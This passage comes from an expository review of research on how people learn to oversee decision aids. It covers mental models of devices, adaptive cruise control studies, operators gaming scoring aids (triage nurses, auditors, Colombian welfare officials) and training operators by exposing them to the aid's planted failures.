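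The shortcuts are the best sign that people reasoned from the mechanism. Kieras and Bovair had made some of the procedures needlessly long. In one malfunction, an indicator showed as soon as the power came on that the booster was broken, which made the remaining steps pointless. A week after the training, people who knew the mechanism took a shortcut on 48% of the trials that allowed one, compared with 16% for the rote learners.

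They were much worse at a different inference. In another malfunction, an indicator showed that the main accumulator was working, but pressing the firing button did nothing. This meant the phasers themselves were broken, so switching to the other accumulator could not help. Anyone who understood the diagram could have worked this out, but about 80% of those who had studied it tried the other accumulator anyway, as did about 90% of the rote learners.

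People who knew the mechanism also more often gave up without pressing the firing button because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work. This mistake made up 28% of their errors (roughly 49 cases) and 5% of the rote learners' errors (roughly 15 cases). An operator who knows a little about how an aid works might similarly persuade herself to reject a correct output.

A second experiment came closer to comparing instruction with use. People had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. Those who knew the mechanism reasoned from it and found the procedures in almost the minimum time. The others used trial and error and found equally correct procedures, but with far more effort. Trial and error is harmless on a laboratory panel that responds at once, but on a hospital ward each attempt could harm a patient.

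Kieras concludes in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model for a Simple Device* that information about a device helps because people can infer the exact steps from it, and that information about the device's overall function and general principles is not important. By this standard, the doctor should learn about the six-hour delay, because it gives her a reason to check the time of the last blood test before trusting the absence of an alert. A lecture on how programmers train a model on old patient records would probably not help her decide which alert to question.

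Two experiments on process control, the running of a plant or similar system from a control panel, suggest different conclusions. *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving in a process control task* (Morris and Rouse, 1985) used a simulated production process called PLANT. All four groups of participants received minimal instructions. One group received nothing else, another also learned operating procedures, a third learned the principles of how the parts of the process affect each other, and the fourth learned both.

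A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things. The instructions made no difference to how much people produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures, but groups that had learned procedures ran the plant more steadily. The lack of any benefit for unfamiliar failures weakens the case for teaching principles, since principles should be most useful for new faults.

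*Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, 2007) compared training that emphasized how a system worked with training that emphasized which procedures to follow. Two groups trained for six hours on a simulated life-support system, the Cabin Air Management System, then ran it for three hours, with loud noise in the middle hour. The group taught mainly how the system worked did better at the main control task, especially when faults were complex or less familiar. The group taught mainly procedures did better at lower-priority tasks and was less affected by the noise.

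Kieras's argument could explain why the two results differ if six hours of training taught people how to use their knowledge of the system and Morris and Rouse's principles did not. Neither experiment tested this, and the simulations differed in too many other ways for a comparison to settle it. Hockey and colleagues recommend training both skills. For a doctor on a noisy ward, this would mean having a few well-practised checks for ordinary nights and knowing enough about the aid to cope when something unusual happens.

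The argument that people must be able to work out what to do from what they learn justifies leaving out a lot of theory, but it doesn't justify teaching only procedures, because a trainer can only write procedures for failures that somebody has foreseen. A doctor who knows about the six-hour delay could predict a failure that nobody has listed. But the mistake with the second accumulator suggests that she may not make this inference by herself, so the trainer would do well to work through a few such inferences with her and let her practise on new ones.

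All of this evidence comes from people who ran machines and dealt with faults, with no adviser whose recommendations they could accept or reject. An operator who knows why a pump has stopped can restart it. A doctor using a diagnostic aid still has to notice when its diagnosis is wrong, even if she knows how the aid reached it.

### What use teaches and what it leaves out

From the start, the cruise control owners did well on questions about what the system does, answering 89.5% correctly in the first test and 87.8% in the last. They did much worse on questions about its limits, which matter most when the system fails. Those scores rose from 57.5% to 65.9%, which could again be chance (p = 0.07). Someone who guessed every true-or-false answer and got nothing for the scenarios would score about 40% on the limits. After six months, the drivers did clearly better than that, but they still got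 about a third of the questions on limits wrong.

Part of the reason is that people can learn only from what happens to them. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes an experiment in which Beggiato and Krems tested how experience changes the understanding of cruise control that people get from a description. They gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of the same system. One was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

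With use, all three groups' ideas about the system moved towards those of the correctly informed group. This is the strongest evidence for learning by use, because even people who started with a false description largely corrected it. But they had to experience the problems first. The experimenters measured attention by giving participants a visual task to do while driving and recording how much of it they did. Correctly informed drivers did less of it when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers whose description had left out the problems did less of it only after each kind of problem had surprised them once.

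Leaving out the system's faults also reduced drivers' trust and acceptance. Among drivers who had heard only good things, both fell throughout the three drives and did not recover. Both rose steadily among correctly informed drivers, even though they met the same failures. They also rose among drivers who had heard about imaginary problems, but from a lower starting point. If this holds for doctors, a hospital that worries about putting them off with a frank list of an aid's faults would do better to hand out the list.

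The imaginary problems faded from people's mental models because they never came up, and by the second drive people were already paying less attention in the situations where the problems were supposed to occur. That was sensible because the problems weren't real, but people can forget a real problem in the same way if it is rare. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, report an experiment in which 15 people read the owner's manual of a car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and then drove it ten times along one route over two months. Learning levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours at the wheel. Limits that the drivers had read about but not encountered tended to drop out of their mental models.

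So using an aid leaves gaps where instruction was missing, and people also forget part of what they were taught as they use it. Suppose that the aid misreads patients who take a certain heart drug, and that one patient in 1,000 takes it. A doctor who sees 500 patients in half a year has about a 61% chance of never seeing such a patient, and by then she may have forgotten the warning from her training. Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodic reminders of a system's limits, which would be easy to provide.

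Another remedy is to make sure that rare problems come up. Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, had drivers complete four simulator sessions about a week apart and tested their knowledge after each. According to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, drivers who met rare situations beyond the system's abilities as well as routine ones understood it better than drivers who met only routine ones. (Experiments with planned failures test whether such practice also helps operators catch errors.)

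Driving is easy to learn from because drivers know within seconds when their car fails to brake for a motorcycle. Our doctor often gets no such feedback, and if a patient recovers despite a wrong diagnosis, the doctor may count the case as a success for the aid. If six months with immediate feedback taught car owners little about the limits of cruise control, six months on a ward could easily teach the doctor less about the limits of the aid.

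### Lessons compared directly with use

Carney and colleagues compared their car owners with two groups from an earlier experiment by largely the same team, reported in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020). Half of the 78 drivers in that experiment had a "strong" mental model of adaptive cruise control and half had a "weak" one. Both groups learned how to switch the system on and adjust it, but only the strong group received detailed information about its functions and limits. The strong group scored 93% on the knowledge test and the weak group scored 66%.

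After six months, the owners scored 74.9%, higher than the weak group and much lower than the strong one. Nobody assigned people to these groups at random. The experimenters placed drivers in the strong or weak group based on their answers to a screening questionnaire about their experience with such systems, so some of the 27-point gap between those groups probably existed before the lesson. The comparison therefore probably overstates the effect of the single lesson, which appears to be about three times that of half a year of driving.

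The comparison favours the lesson in two other ways. The strong group took the test in the same session in which they had heard the answers, while the owners had no refresher. The owners had also learned from cruise control systems of many makes, which differ in their limits, so an answer that was wrong on the test may have been right for an owner's own car. The owners' scores changed so little that the lesson probably did teach people more about limits than six months of driving, but these figures don't show how much more.

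Kulesza and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison using a music recommender, a program that chooses songs for personal radio stations. They randomly assigned 62 people, only one of whom had any background in computer science, to a short or a long tutorial. The short one took 15 minutes and covered the controls. The long one added 15 minutes on how the program worked, such as how it measures the similarity of two artists from the words people use to describe them. Both groups had the same amount of practice during the tutorial. They then used the program at home for five days, and were asked to use it for at least two hours in total.

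The test had six questions about how to get a certain result, such as more music by artists similar to the Beatles. Participants chose one of four actions and said how many of the answers they had been able to rule out. They gained up to 4 points for a correct answer and lost up to 4 for a wrong one, depending on their confidence, so scores could range from −24 to 24. People who had taken the longer tutorial scored higher on both the first and fifth days, and the difference did not depend on the weighting by confidence.

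Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so people with the short tutorial did not catch up by using the program, and those with the long one did not forget what they had learned. In the simulator, by contrast, drivers given a false description of cruise control largely corrected it. One likely reason is that when a car fails to slow down, the driver sees exactly what the system can't do, while the program could pick a song somebody dislikes for many reasons. Wrong diagnoses on the ward are more like the songs, because the doctor sees that the aid said sepsis when the patient was bleeding, but not which reading led to the mistake.

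The longer tutorial took twice as long, which breaks one of the conditions for a fair comparison. Two hours of use produced no measurable gain, so another 15 minutes of unguided practice is unlikely to have closed the gap. Fifteen minutes of coached practice on the same kinds of problem might have closed it, but nobody tried this.

### Whether people who understand more oversee better

The experiment with strong and weak mental models is the most direct test. In the simulator, the cruise control failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone, and a car ahead that had drifted towards the shoulder. Drivers in the strong group were more likely than drivers in the weak group to switch the system off for the motorcycle, and equally likely to do so in the other two cases. When drivers in the weak group switched it off, they took longer in all three cases and came much closer to the obstacle.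 The weak group also had more collisions, though there were few overall.

In another event, the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a slow vehicle, and the cruise control detected it and began to brake. Here too, the strong group was more likely to take over. Taking over was not necessarily a mistake, because the car was closing in fast and a careful driver might have wanted to slow down sooner. But a group that intervenes at least as often when the system fails and more often when it works may just be more willing to intervene. In signal detection terms, the lesson could have shifted the drivers' criterion, whether or not it also improved their sensitivity. Faster reactions don't rule this out, since a warier driver also brakes sooner.

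Carney and colleagues tested 27 of the car owners in the same simulator after their six months and found no significant correlation between knowledge test scores and reaction times in any of the three failures. They blame the small sample, and note that higher scores did go with faster reactions once they added the strong and weak groups. But the strong group had both higher scores and faster reactions than the weak one, so pooling the groups would produce a correlation even if knowledge made no difference within any of them. The drivers' previous experience could account for some of the correlation.

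The differences between groups also depended on the event. For the motorcycle, the strong group reacted faster than both the owners and the weak group. For the drifting car, the owners reacted about as fast as the strong group, and both were faster than the weak group. For the work zone, the owners' reaction times did not differ significantly from either other group's. Since nobody had tested the owners when they bought their cars, these results can't show whether their driving had improved.

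*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that users' mental models of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. A test of what operators know may therefore give an employer a better idea of how they will behave in an emergency than a questionnaire about trust.

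In the music recommender study, the people whose mental models improved most over the five days were significantly more likely to get the program to play what they wanted. Better understanding may have led to better control, or people who enjoyed adjusting the program may have both learned more and ended up more satisfied. Satisfaction is also a doubtful measure of oversight, because a music recommender is meant to give people what they like, while a diagnostic aid would defeat its purpose if it simply gave doctors the diagnosis they preferred.

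Morris and Rouse found no such link for the tasks that mattered most, so an exam at the end of a course may be a poor way to judge the course. Both findings could hold if drivers benefited from knowing specific situations in which to take over, such as a motorcycle ahead, while people taught the principles of PLANT had nothing so definite to look for.

These studies suggest that knowing an aid's limits is the kind of knowledge most likely to improve oversight, but almost all the evidence comes from drivers. The experiments don't show whether this knowledge makes people better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, because none of them gave people enough of both to estimate d', the measure of that ability.

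## Gaming the aid: when operators steer it to the answer they want

An operator who knows which inputs move an aid's output can use that knowledge to spot wrong outputs or to get the output she wants. She games the aid when, to get a certain output, she enters a value she would not have chosen from the evidence for that input alone. Entering a false value by accident is a mistake rather than gaming, and there is nothing wrong with entering a true value while hoping for a certain output.

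### Telling gaming from a correction

Suppose a nurse in an emergency department uses an aid that scores how urgent each patient's case is. Patients who score 50 or more see a doctor at once, and the others wait. One input is a pain rating from 0 to 10, which is added to the score. A man comes in with stomach pain, the nurse enters a rating of 5, and the score is 48. She thinks he is sicker than that, so she changes the rating to 7, which raises the score to 50.

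Whether she has gamed the aid depends on where the 7 came from. The table compares this with other ways the man might see a doctor at once.

| What happens | What it is |
|---|---|
| She asks him again, he says his pain is a 7, and she enters 7 | Correcting an input |
| She leaves the score at 48, sends him to the doctor anyway and records why | Open override |
| The form has no field for confusion, so she adds two points of pain for every confused patient, whatever the score | Workaround for a missing field |
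| His pain is a 5, but he says 7 to be seen sooner, and she believes him | Gaming by the person being scored |
| She still thinks his pain is a 5, but enters 7 because the cut-off is 50 | Gaming by the operator |

Except for the override, all of these leave the same rating and score in his file. A good test for gaming is whether the nurse would have entered 7 without knowing how it would affect the score. If she is worried because his skin is grey, and the form has no field for that, her worry is reasonable but the 7 is still gaming. If she recorded grey skin this way for every patient, it would be a workaround instead.

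Even honest corrections can distort the scores if an operator makes them selectively. Suppose she asks again when a patient scores 48 or 49, but not when one scores 50 or 51. She will then correct some of the mistakes that keep patients waiting, but none that move patients ahead wrongly. This isn't gaming as long as she enters whatever the patient says the second time, but it pushes scores up, as gaming does.

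The nurse may well be right that the man can't wait, but an override would get him to the doctor just as fast and leave a record that she and the aid disagreed. If she games the aid instead, the file shows that the aid rated him urgent, and the aid is credited with a correct rating if he turns out to be seriously ill. The hospital can't learn from an error missing from its records. An evaluator who calculates what share of wrong outputs she rejects would also miss it, because the file shows that she accepted the aid's advice. The doctor will also read a pain rating that the patient never gave.

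### How to detect gaming

One sign of gaming is bunching, an unusual number of scores just on the favourable side of a cut-off. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 90 score between 50 and 52 and only 30 score between 47 and 49. Dividing the difference between these shares by the three points on each side gives

(0.09 − 0.03) / 3 = 0.02

Without gaming, the figure should be close to zero, since scores of 49 and 50 should be about equally common. Bunching is easy to check for because the check needs only the final scores, but it does not show which patients have false scores or whether the patient or the nurse gave the false answer. Selective correction also produces bunching. The check detects nothing if an aid has no cut-off or if each operator is aiming for a different answer.

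If the software logs every entry, an evaluator can count how often operators change an input after seeing the output. This catches the nurse who changes 5 to 7, but not one who knows the formula well enough to enter 7 the first time. The count also includes genuine corrections, so the evaluator has to check whether there was new evidence for each change.

The most direct method is to have a second person enter the same case without seeing the first person's inputs or score. If two nurses' pain ratings are about the same for most patients, but the first nurse's are two points higher for patients who score just over 50, the first nurse has probably been steering the score. Chance alone will usually produce some difference in any group of patients chosen for their first score, so the best comparison is with patients who scored just under 50. This method requires a second assessment of each patient,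 and pain may change between the two, so it suits a small sample better than a whole ward.

### Auditors who work backwards

An auditor who checks a company's accounts usually examines a sample of the items in each account. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes an aid for choosing the sample size, which uses the formula

sample size = (value of the account / tolerable misstatement) × assurance factor

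The tolerable misstatement is the largest error the auditor can accept in the account. The assurance factor ranges from 1 to 3, and she looks it up in a table after judging how likely the company's controls are to miss an error and how much she relies on her other tests.

Suppose an inventory account is worth $3,758,000 and the tolerable misstatement is $160,000. An auditor who rates the risk as slightly below maximum and her reliance on other tests as "moderate" gets a factor of 2.0 and a sample of 47 items. If she changes "moderate" to "substantial", the factor drops to 1.6 and the sample to 38. She then has nine fewer items to check, and it would be hard to prove that her rating is wrong.

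*Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors* (Farewell, 2001) describes how Kachelmeier and Messier tested in 1990 whether auditors steered a sample-size aid to the answer they wanted. Some auditors used an earlier version of the aid. Others supplied only the inputs, without knowing how the formula would combine them. The sample sizes calculated from the second group's inputs were significantly larger than those of the first group. Kachelmeier and Messier concluded that auditors with the aid had worked backwards, choosing inputs that gave the sample size they had in mind.

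Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen (2001), in *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance*, repeated the test with 149 experienced auditors and a revised aid that included an optional worksheet for calculating the tolerable misstatement. The worksheet made sample sizes less variable and slightly larger, but auditors continued to work backwards, which is unsurprising because the worksheet let them choose the assurance factor.

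Both experiments inferred what auditors did from differences between groups, but Farewell recorded it directly with software that logged each input. Farewell randomly gave audit seniors and managers from one international firm either the firm's aid or the AICPA's. After seeing a sample size, they indicated whether it was the one they wanted, and they could change their inputs as often as they liked.

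Farewell left out 40 auditors who had received the firm's aid but had never used it before. Of the remaining 70, 21 changed their inputs after seeing the result. These were 15 of the 46 auditors with the familiar aid (33%) and 6 of the 24 with the unfamiliar one (25%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The wish to do less work doesn't fully explain why auditors changed the inputs. Among those who changed inputs and said they had been dissatisfied with the first result, eight ended with a smaller sample, five with a larger one and eight with the same one. In a review of research on audit sampling, Elder and colleagues do report that auditors may understate risk to reduce testing, though some of that research predates the current standards. Other auditors apparently trusted their own idea of a sensible sample more than the aid's.

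Some of these changes may not have been gaming. "Moderate" reliance is a judgment, and a surprising sample size is a fair reason to reconsider it. Farewell also points out that an auditor may work backwards to fix an error. But auditors could also have adjusted the inputs in their heads before typing anything, which the software would have missed. Asking auditors whether they wanted the sample size may also have encouraged changes. The rate of gaming in real audits could therefore be higher or lower than 30%.

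A better sign of harm is whether the output still follows the evidence. Auditors who assume that more of a company's controls have passed a test should need smaller samples. Farewell concludes that working backwards eliminated this relationship, but across all the auditors it only weakened. The correlation between controls tested and sample size was −0.25 before any changes and −0.18 after them, and both were statistically significant. Among auditors using the firm's aid in its normal form, the correlation was −0.30 before the changes, already just short of significance, and weaker afterwards.

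Grant Thornton, whose auditors took part, may have made gaming more attractive by requiring a written justification from anyone who departed from the aid's sample size by ten items or more. Changing an input took a click or two and needed no explanation. Employers often demand a reason for an override so that operators think before they overrule the aid, but an operator who has already made up her mind may change the inputs instead. Farewell suggests that the software could also ask for a justification when an auditor changes inputs after seeing the result, which would remove part of gaming's advantage.

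### Welfare scores in Colombia

The largest body of evidence concerns a poverty score that the Colombian government used to decide who could receive subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Municipalities interviewed households about their housing, schooling, income and possessions, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. City families scoring 47 or less qualified for the insurance.

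*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the scores of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the government taught municipal officials the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before then, there was no clear jump in the number of scores at 47, the eligibility cutoff. From 1998, many more people scored just under the cutoff than just over it, and the gap grew over the following years.

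Camacho and Conover then recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched, so whoever was cheating had usually gamed the aid in the sense used here, by changing the answers and letting the program calculate a false score. In a few municipalities, somebody seems to have typed in the score directly, because the records contain zeros and whole numbers that the formula could not have produced from those answers.

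They also looked for families in the same municipality and month who had almost identical answers. They found about 415,000 people with suspicious records, 97% of whom scored below 47. In a national household survey from 1993, when nobody had a reason to cheat, only about half of people scored that low. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people on a single day. All of them had a score of 31, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data entry clerk. These people lived in different neighbourhoods, so they can hardly have copied each other's answers.

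The identical records and the political pattern both point to organised changes by officials, although some of the people being scored also cheated. Families reportedly hid their belongings or borrowed children to appear poorer. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and mayors or their parties could hope to win votes from people who received benefits. Where the previous election had been one standard deviation closer, the jump was 0.18 standard deviations larger on average. There was also some evidence that the jump was smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, where officials were more likely to be caught.

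Before 1998, municipalities carried out unusually many interviews around elections. Many people thought an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, so a politician could win votes by sending interviewers. In the published version of the paper, Camacho and Conover (2011) call this early behaviour strategic and the later changes to scores corrupt, though officials wanted votes in both cases.

The timing is strong evidence that knowing the formula led to gaming, but other explanations remain possible. During the same period, the public was learning that people needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave officials another reason to lower scores. Camacho and Conover rule out several other causes. For example, changes in the economy cannot explain the jump at 47, because the same formula produced no such jump in household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003.

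A nurse who worries about a patient wants the right answer and thinks the aid has got it wrong. An official who trades welfare scores for votes may know that the aid's answer was right, so training could affect the two quite differently.

### Caseworkers and probation officers

Child welfare workers may have both kinds of motive. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena and colleagues, 2021) is based on eight months of research at an agency in the American Midwest that looked after about 1,300 children. The researchers observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. Workers at the agency rated each child's needs and behaviour using the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS). Its designers meant it to help people communicate about a child and plan services, but the agency also used it to decide what level of foster care a child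 needed and how much to pay the foster parents.

A worker who thinks a foster family needs more money therefore has a reason to rate the child's needs as more severe than she believes they are. She also knows how the ratings work, because every worker at the agency was certified to conduct the assessment. And 80% of those interviewed said they no longer had discretion over decisions for the children assigned to them, because CANS made several of these decisions. For them, the ratings may be the only place left to exercise judgment. These conditions make gaming likely, but we can't infer from them how often it happens. To measure that, the agency could have a second worker rate some of the same children without knowing what the ratings would be used for.

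Probation officers work with similar tools, which estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. *Negotiated Risk* (Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull, 2014) examines the common view that such tools have replaced much of their users' discretion. Officers can keep some discretion even with a fixed formula if they have to make a judgment to fill in the form. For example, two officers could disagree about whether a man's friends are a bad influence, and the formula would then give him two different risk scores. An officer games the tool by deciding on the risk level first and picking the answer about the man's friends to match, not merely by disagreeing with a colleague.

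### Whether teaching the rule encourages gaming

The argument that system instruction encourages gaming is that operators can steer an aid only if they know which inputs move its output and in which direction, and system instruction teaches them this.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. A driver needs to know where the accelerator is to speed, but driving lessons might still reduce speeding. The argument also requires that operators are unlikely to pick up the knowledge by themselves, that some of them want to use it to game the aid, and that the lesson doesn't discourage gaming more than it enables it.

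Operators can certainly learn some rules through use. The nurse would find out within a few shifts that a higher pain rating raises the score. Farewell's auditors needed even less time, because the program let them try different inputs until they liked the result. A quarter of those with an aid they had never used before changed their inputs. When an aid responds at once and allows unlimited attempts, keeping its formula secret offers little protection. (Somebody who re-runs an AI system until it agrees with her does not need to know its rules either.)

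But people can be slow to learn how an aid works just by using it. Farewell asked auditors to pick the sample size that their firm's aid would give in five situations. Those who had used the aid more often came slightly closer overall, but didn't get significantly more answers exactly right. In a version of the firm's aid with a rearranged table, 11 of the 31 auditors who had used the paper form changed their inputs, compared with 7 of the 25 who had not. These numbers are too small to show that experience makes a difference. In Colombia, municipalities had worked with the scoring system for about three years without clear bunching at 47, but bunching appeared within months of the lesson on the formula. The system had more than 30 questions and a weighted formula, so officials would have found it much harder to work out the rule than the nurse would.

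The argument also applies only where operators have a motive to game the aid. If nobody gains from a particular output and operators generally agree with the aid, they can learn the whole formula and have no reason to abuse it. The Colombian results fit this, since bunching under the same formula was greater where an extra vote was worth more. But the motive need not be selfish. The five auditors who ended with larger samples had presumably given themselves more work, and our nurse gains nothing from sending the man to a doctor. Any operator who disagrees with an aid has some reason to game it, so a hospital can't rely on hiring honest people to prevent gaming.

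Instruction could therefore reduce gaming by reducing disagreement with the aid. If the nurse learns that the aid gives little weight to pain because pain predicts emergencies poorly, she may decide that 48 is a reasonable score. Farewell predicted that auditors would work backwards more with the unfamiliar aid because its results would surprise them more often. Earlier evidence for this came from Kachelmeier and Messier's experiment, in which auditors from a firm with its own sampling aid had intuitions closer to the AICPA aid's answers than other auditors did, perhaps because they had absorbed their firm's way of thinking. Similarly, drivers who heard about the limits of cruise control before using it came to accept it more, even though they then encountered those limits.

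Farewell's results didn't support the prediction, but they were not strong evidence against it. Working backwards was about 8 percentage points more common with the familiar aid, but with groups of 46 and 24, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 14 points less common to 30 points more common. The result is therefore consistent with familiarity reducing gaming a good deal or more than doubling it. Being familiar with an aid is also different from being taught how it works.

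Instruction seems most likely to encourage gaming when the rule is hard to discover, the lesson includes its exact weights and cut-offs, and operators have a lot to gain from a certain output. All three conditions held in Colombia. A lesson about an aid's limits is less risky, and the driving experiments suggest that it is also more useful for oversight. If the nurse learns that the aid underestimates internal bleeding in patients who take blood thinners, she knows when to doubt a low score, but not how much she would have to raise the pain rating to bring the score to 50. She still needs a quick way to act on her doubt openly, because otherwise the lesson only gives her another reason to change the pain rating.

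Decision-theory instruction could also lead operators to game the aid, although it teaches them nothing about the inputs and so can't make them better at steering it. A nurse who has learned to weigh the harm of a missed emergency against the burden of a needless examination may conclude that the cut-off should be lowered to 45. If she has no say in the cut-off and overrides take ten minutes of paperwork, she can get the same effect by adding a few points to the patient's pain score.

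None of these studies randomly assigned operators to different kinds of training and then measured gaming. Farewell assigned auditors to different aids, and all the Colombian officials received the formula. A direct test could train groups of nurses for equal time on the aid's limits, its formula, decision theory or practice, and give a comparison group a neutral briefing. All of them would then assess the same recorded patients, including some the aid scores wrongly, and could override the aid whenever they liked. Another group would rate the patients' symptoms without seeing any scores, to provide honest ratings for comparison. A log of changed inputs would not be enough to measure gaming, because nurses who had learned the formula could enter the rating they needed on the first attempt and would look more honest than nurses who had to experiment.

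## Catching the aid's errors: warnings compared with experienced failures

Operators who never game an aid may still accept its mistakes. Employers can warn them that the aid is sometimes wrong, or can have it make planted errors during practice sessions (failure exposure). Failure exposure takes more work than a one-sentence warning, because someone has to prepare the faulty cases and make sure that trainees notice them.

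### Why ordinary use teaches little about rare errors

Operators might seem likely to meet enough errors at work without any planning. Whether they do depends on how often the aid is wrong. If it is wrong in a share e of cases, and one error doesn't make another more likely, then

chance of meeting no error in n cases = (1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 1%, the chance of meeting no error in 100 cases is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If 100 doctors each handled 100 patients with such an aid, about 37 of them could honestly say that they had never seen it make a mistake. A doctor needs 299 cases for a 95% chance of meeting at least one error. (Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answer.)

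| Error rate | Chance of no error in 100 cases | Cases for a 50% chance of meeting one | Cases for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.01% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 | 2,995 |

Slides on the website of the US National Academies, which advise on science, use the term "black swan" for a failure with a rate of 0.1% in the population, and list its frequency for the typical user as "never".

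Real errors also tend to cluster. If an aid fails mainly on patients who take a certain drug, a doctor on one ward may see several errors in a month while colleagues on other wards see none for years. For the same overall error rate, more doctors see no errors when the errors are clustered.

The table assumes that the doctor recognises every error she meets. If she recognises only half of them, she learns as slowly as if the error rate were 0.5%, and needs 598 cases instead of 299. If she recognises one in ten, she needs about 3,000. A doctor who relies too much on the aid checks less and recognises fewer errors, so she is unlikely to find out that she is relying on it too much.

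An error the operator doesn't recognise may even do harm, because she counts it as a success. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey propose two feedback loops in *Misuse of automation* (2010). In one, good advice raises her trust, so she puts less effort into checking, and if nothing bad happens, she checks even less. In the other, a failure lowers her trust, so she checks more. If the aid is wrong once in a hundred cases, she sees good advice 99 times for each failure, and the failure lowers her trust only if she notices it.

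### A task that records what people check

Reichenbach and colleagues belong to a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology that has run several experiments on exposing people to an aid's failures. Participants operated AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. AutoCAMS adds a decision aid to the Cabin Air Management System, which Hockey and colleagues used to compare training in how a system works with training in procedures.

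The simulated system normally keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range by itself. Now and then a valve leaks or a sensor fails. The aid then raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists the steps for dealing with the fault. In the basic version, the operator carries out these steps and orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right. Meanwhile, she has to record a reading every minute and click a symbol whenever it appears, so she can't give the aid her full attention.

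She can check the aid's work against the tank levels, the gas flows and graphs of the last four minutes. Each stays hidden until she clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds. The software logs every click, and the researchers used the log to score two kinds of checking.

The first measure is how often the operator checks readings when there is no alarm, scored as the number she opens per minute during the two minutes before a fault. A low score suggests that she is relying on the aid to notice problems.

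The second is checking a diagnosis. The researchers listed beforehand which readings were relevant to each diagnosis, then calculated what share of them a participant opened before ordering the repair. If four readings were relevant and she opened three, she scored 0.75. They set no standard for the first kind of checking, so the score for that kind shows whether one group looked more often than another, but not whether either looked often enough.

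### Practising with missed faults

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this task to expose some trainees to wrong diagnoses during practice, while only telling others that the aid might fail. The exposed trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not open more readings when there was no alarm. They seemed to distrust only the part of the aid that had failed during practice.

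Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested whether the same is true in reverse by training people with missed faults. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following instructions. In the first of two four-hour sessions, the students practised finding and managing faults by hand. In the second, they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

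The aid announced and diagnosed all ten faults correctly for half of the students, the warned group. For the exposed group, it failed to announce two of the ten but diagnosed the other eight correctly. To make sure the exposed students noticed both failures, the experimenters had them write down every fault and gave them feedback after every 20 minutes of practice.

Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine, the 11th and the 12th correctly. It did not announce the 10th and 13th, and it misdiagnosed the 14th.

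| | Warned group | Exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute without an alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

(The percentages for the first fault fit eight out of ten people and two out of 11. Since the warned group had 12 members, a couple of them seem to be missing from the count.)

The exposed group did far better at the first unannounced fault, even though both groups had heard the same warning and practised for the same time. Knowing that the aid could fail evidently did not prepare most of the warning-only students for an actual failure. Every group was warned, though, so the experiment can't show whether the warning had any effect.

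The exposed students had also been opening about a third more readings. This extra checking could explain why they caught the fault, although the students who caught it had not checked significantly more than those who missed it. With so few participants, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, or exposure may have helped in a way that a count of clicks doesn't capture.

By the second unannounced fault, the warned group had caught up with the exposed group. One failure during the test had apparently taught them what the exposed group had learned during practice. Missing that fault in the simulator harmed no one, but a doctor who learned this way on a hospital ward would already have missed a bleeding patient.

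### Experience with one kind of error does not prepare people for another

The practice with missed faults did not lead students to check diagnoses more thoroughly. During the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

By the time of the wrong diagnosis, the warned group had also seen the aid miss two faults in the test, so the equal error rates don't compare students who had seen failures with students who hadn't. They do show that about 17 of the 23 students followed the wrong diagnosis even after seeing the aid miss two faults, one of them quite recently. The checking scores compare the groups more fairly because they come from before the first missed fault.

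The two Berlin experiments suggest that people learn to check for the kind of failure they have experienced. Those who have met wrong diagnoses check diagnoses, and those who have met missed faults look for faults that the aid has not announced. Following a wrong diagnosis and missing an unannounced fault also seem to be separate problems. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened a smaller share of the relevant readings earlier in the test (49%, compared with 89% for those who rejected it), but they had not looked at fewer readings when there was no alarm or missed more unannounced faults.

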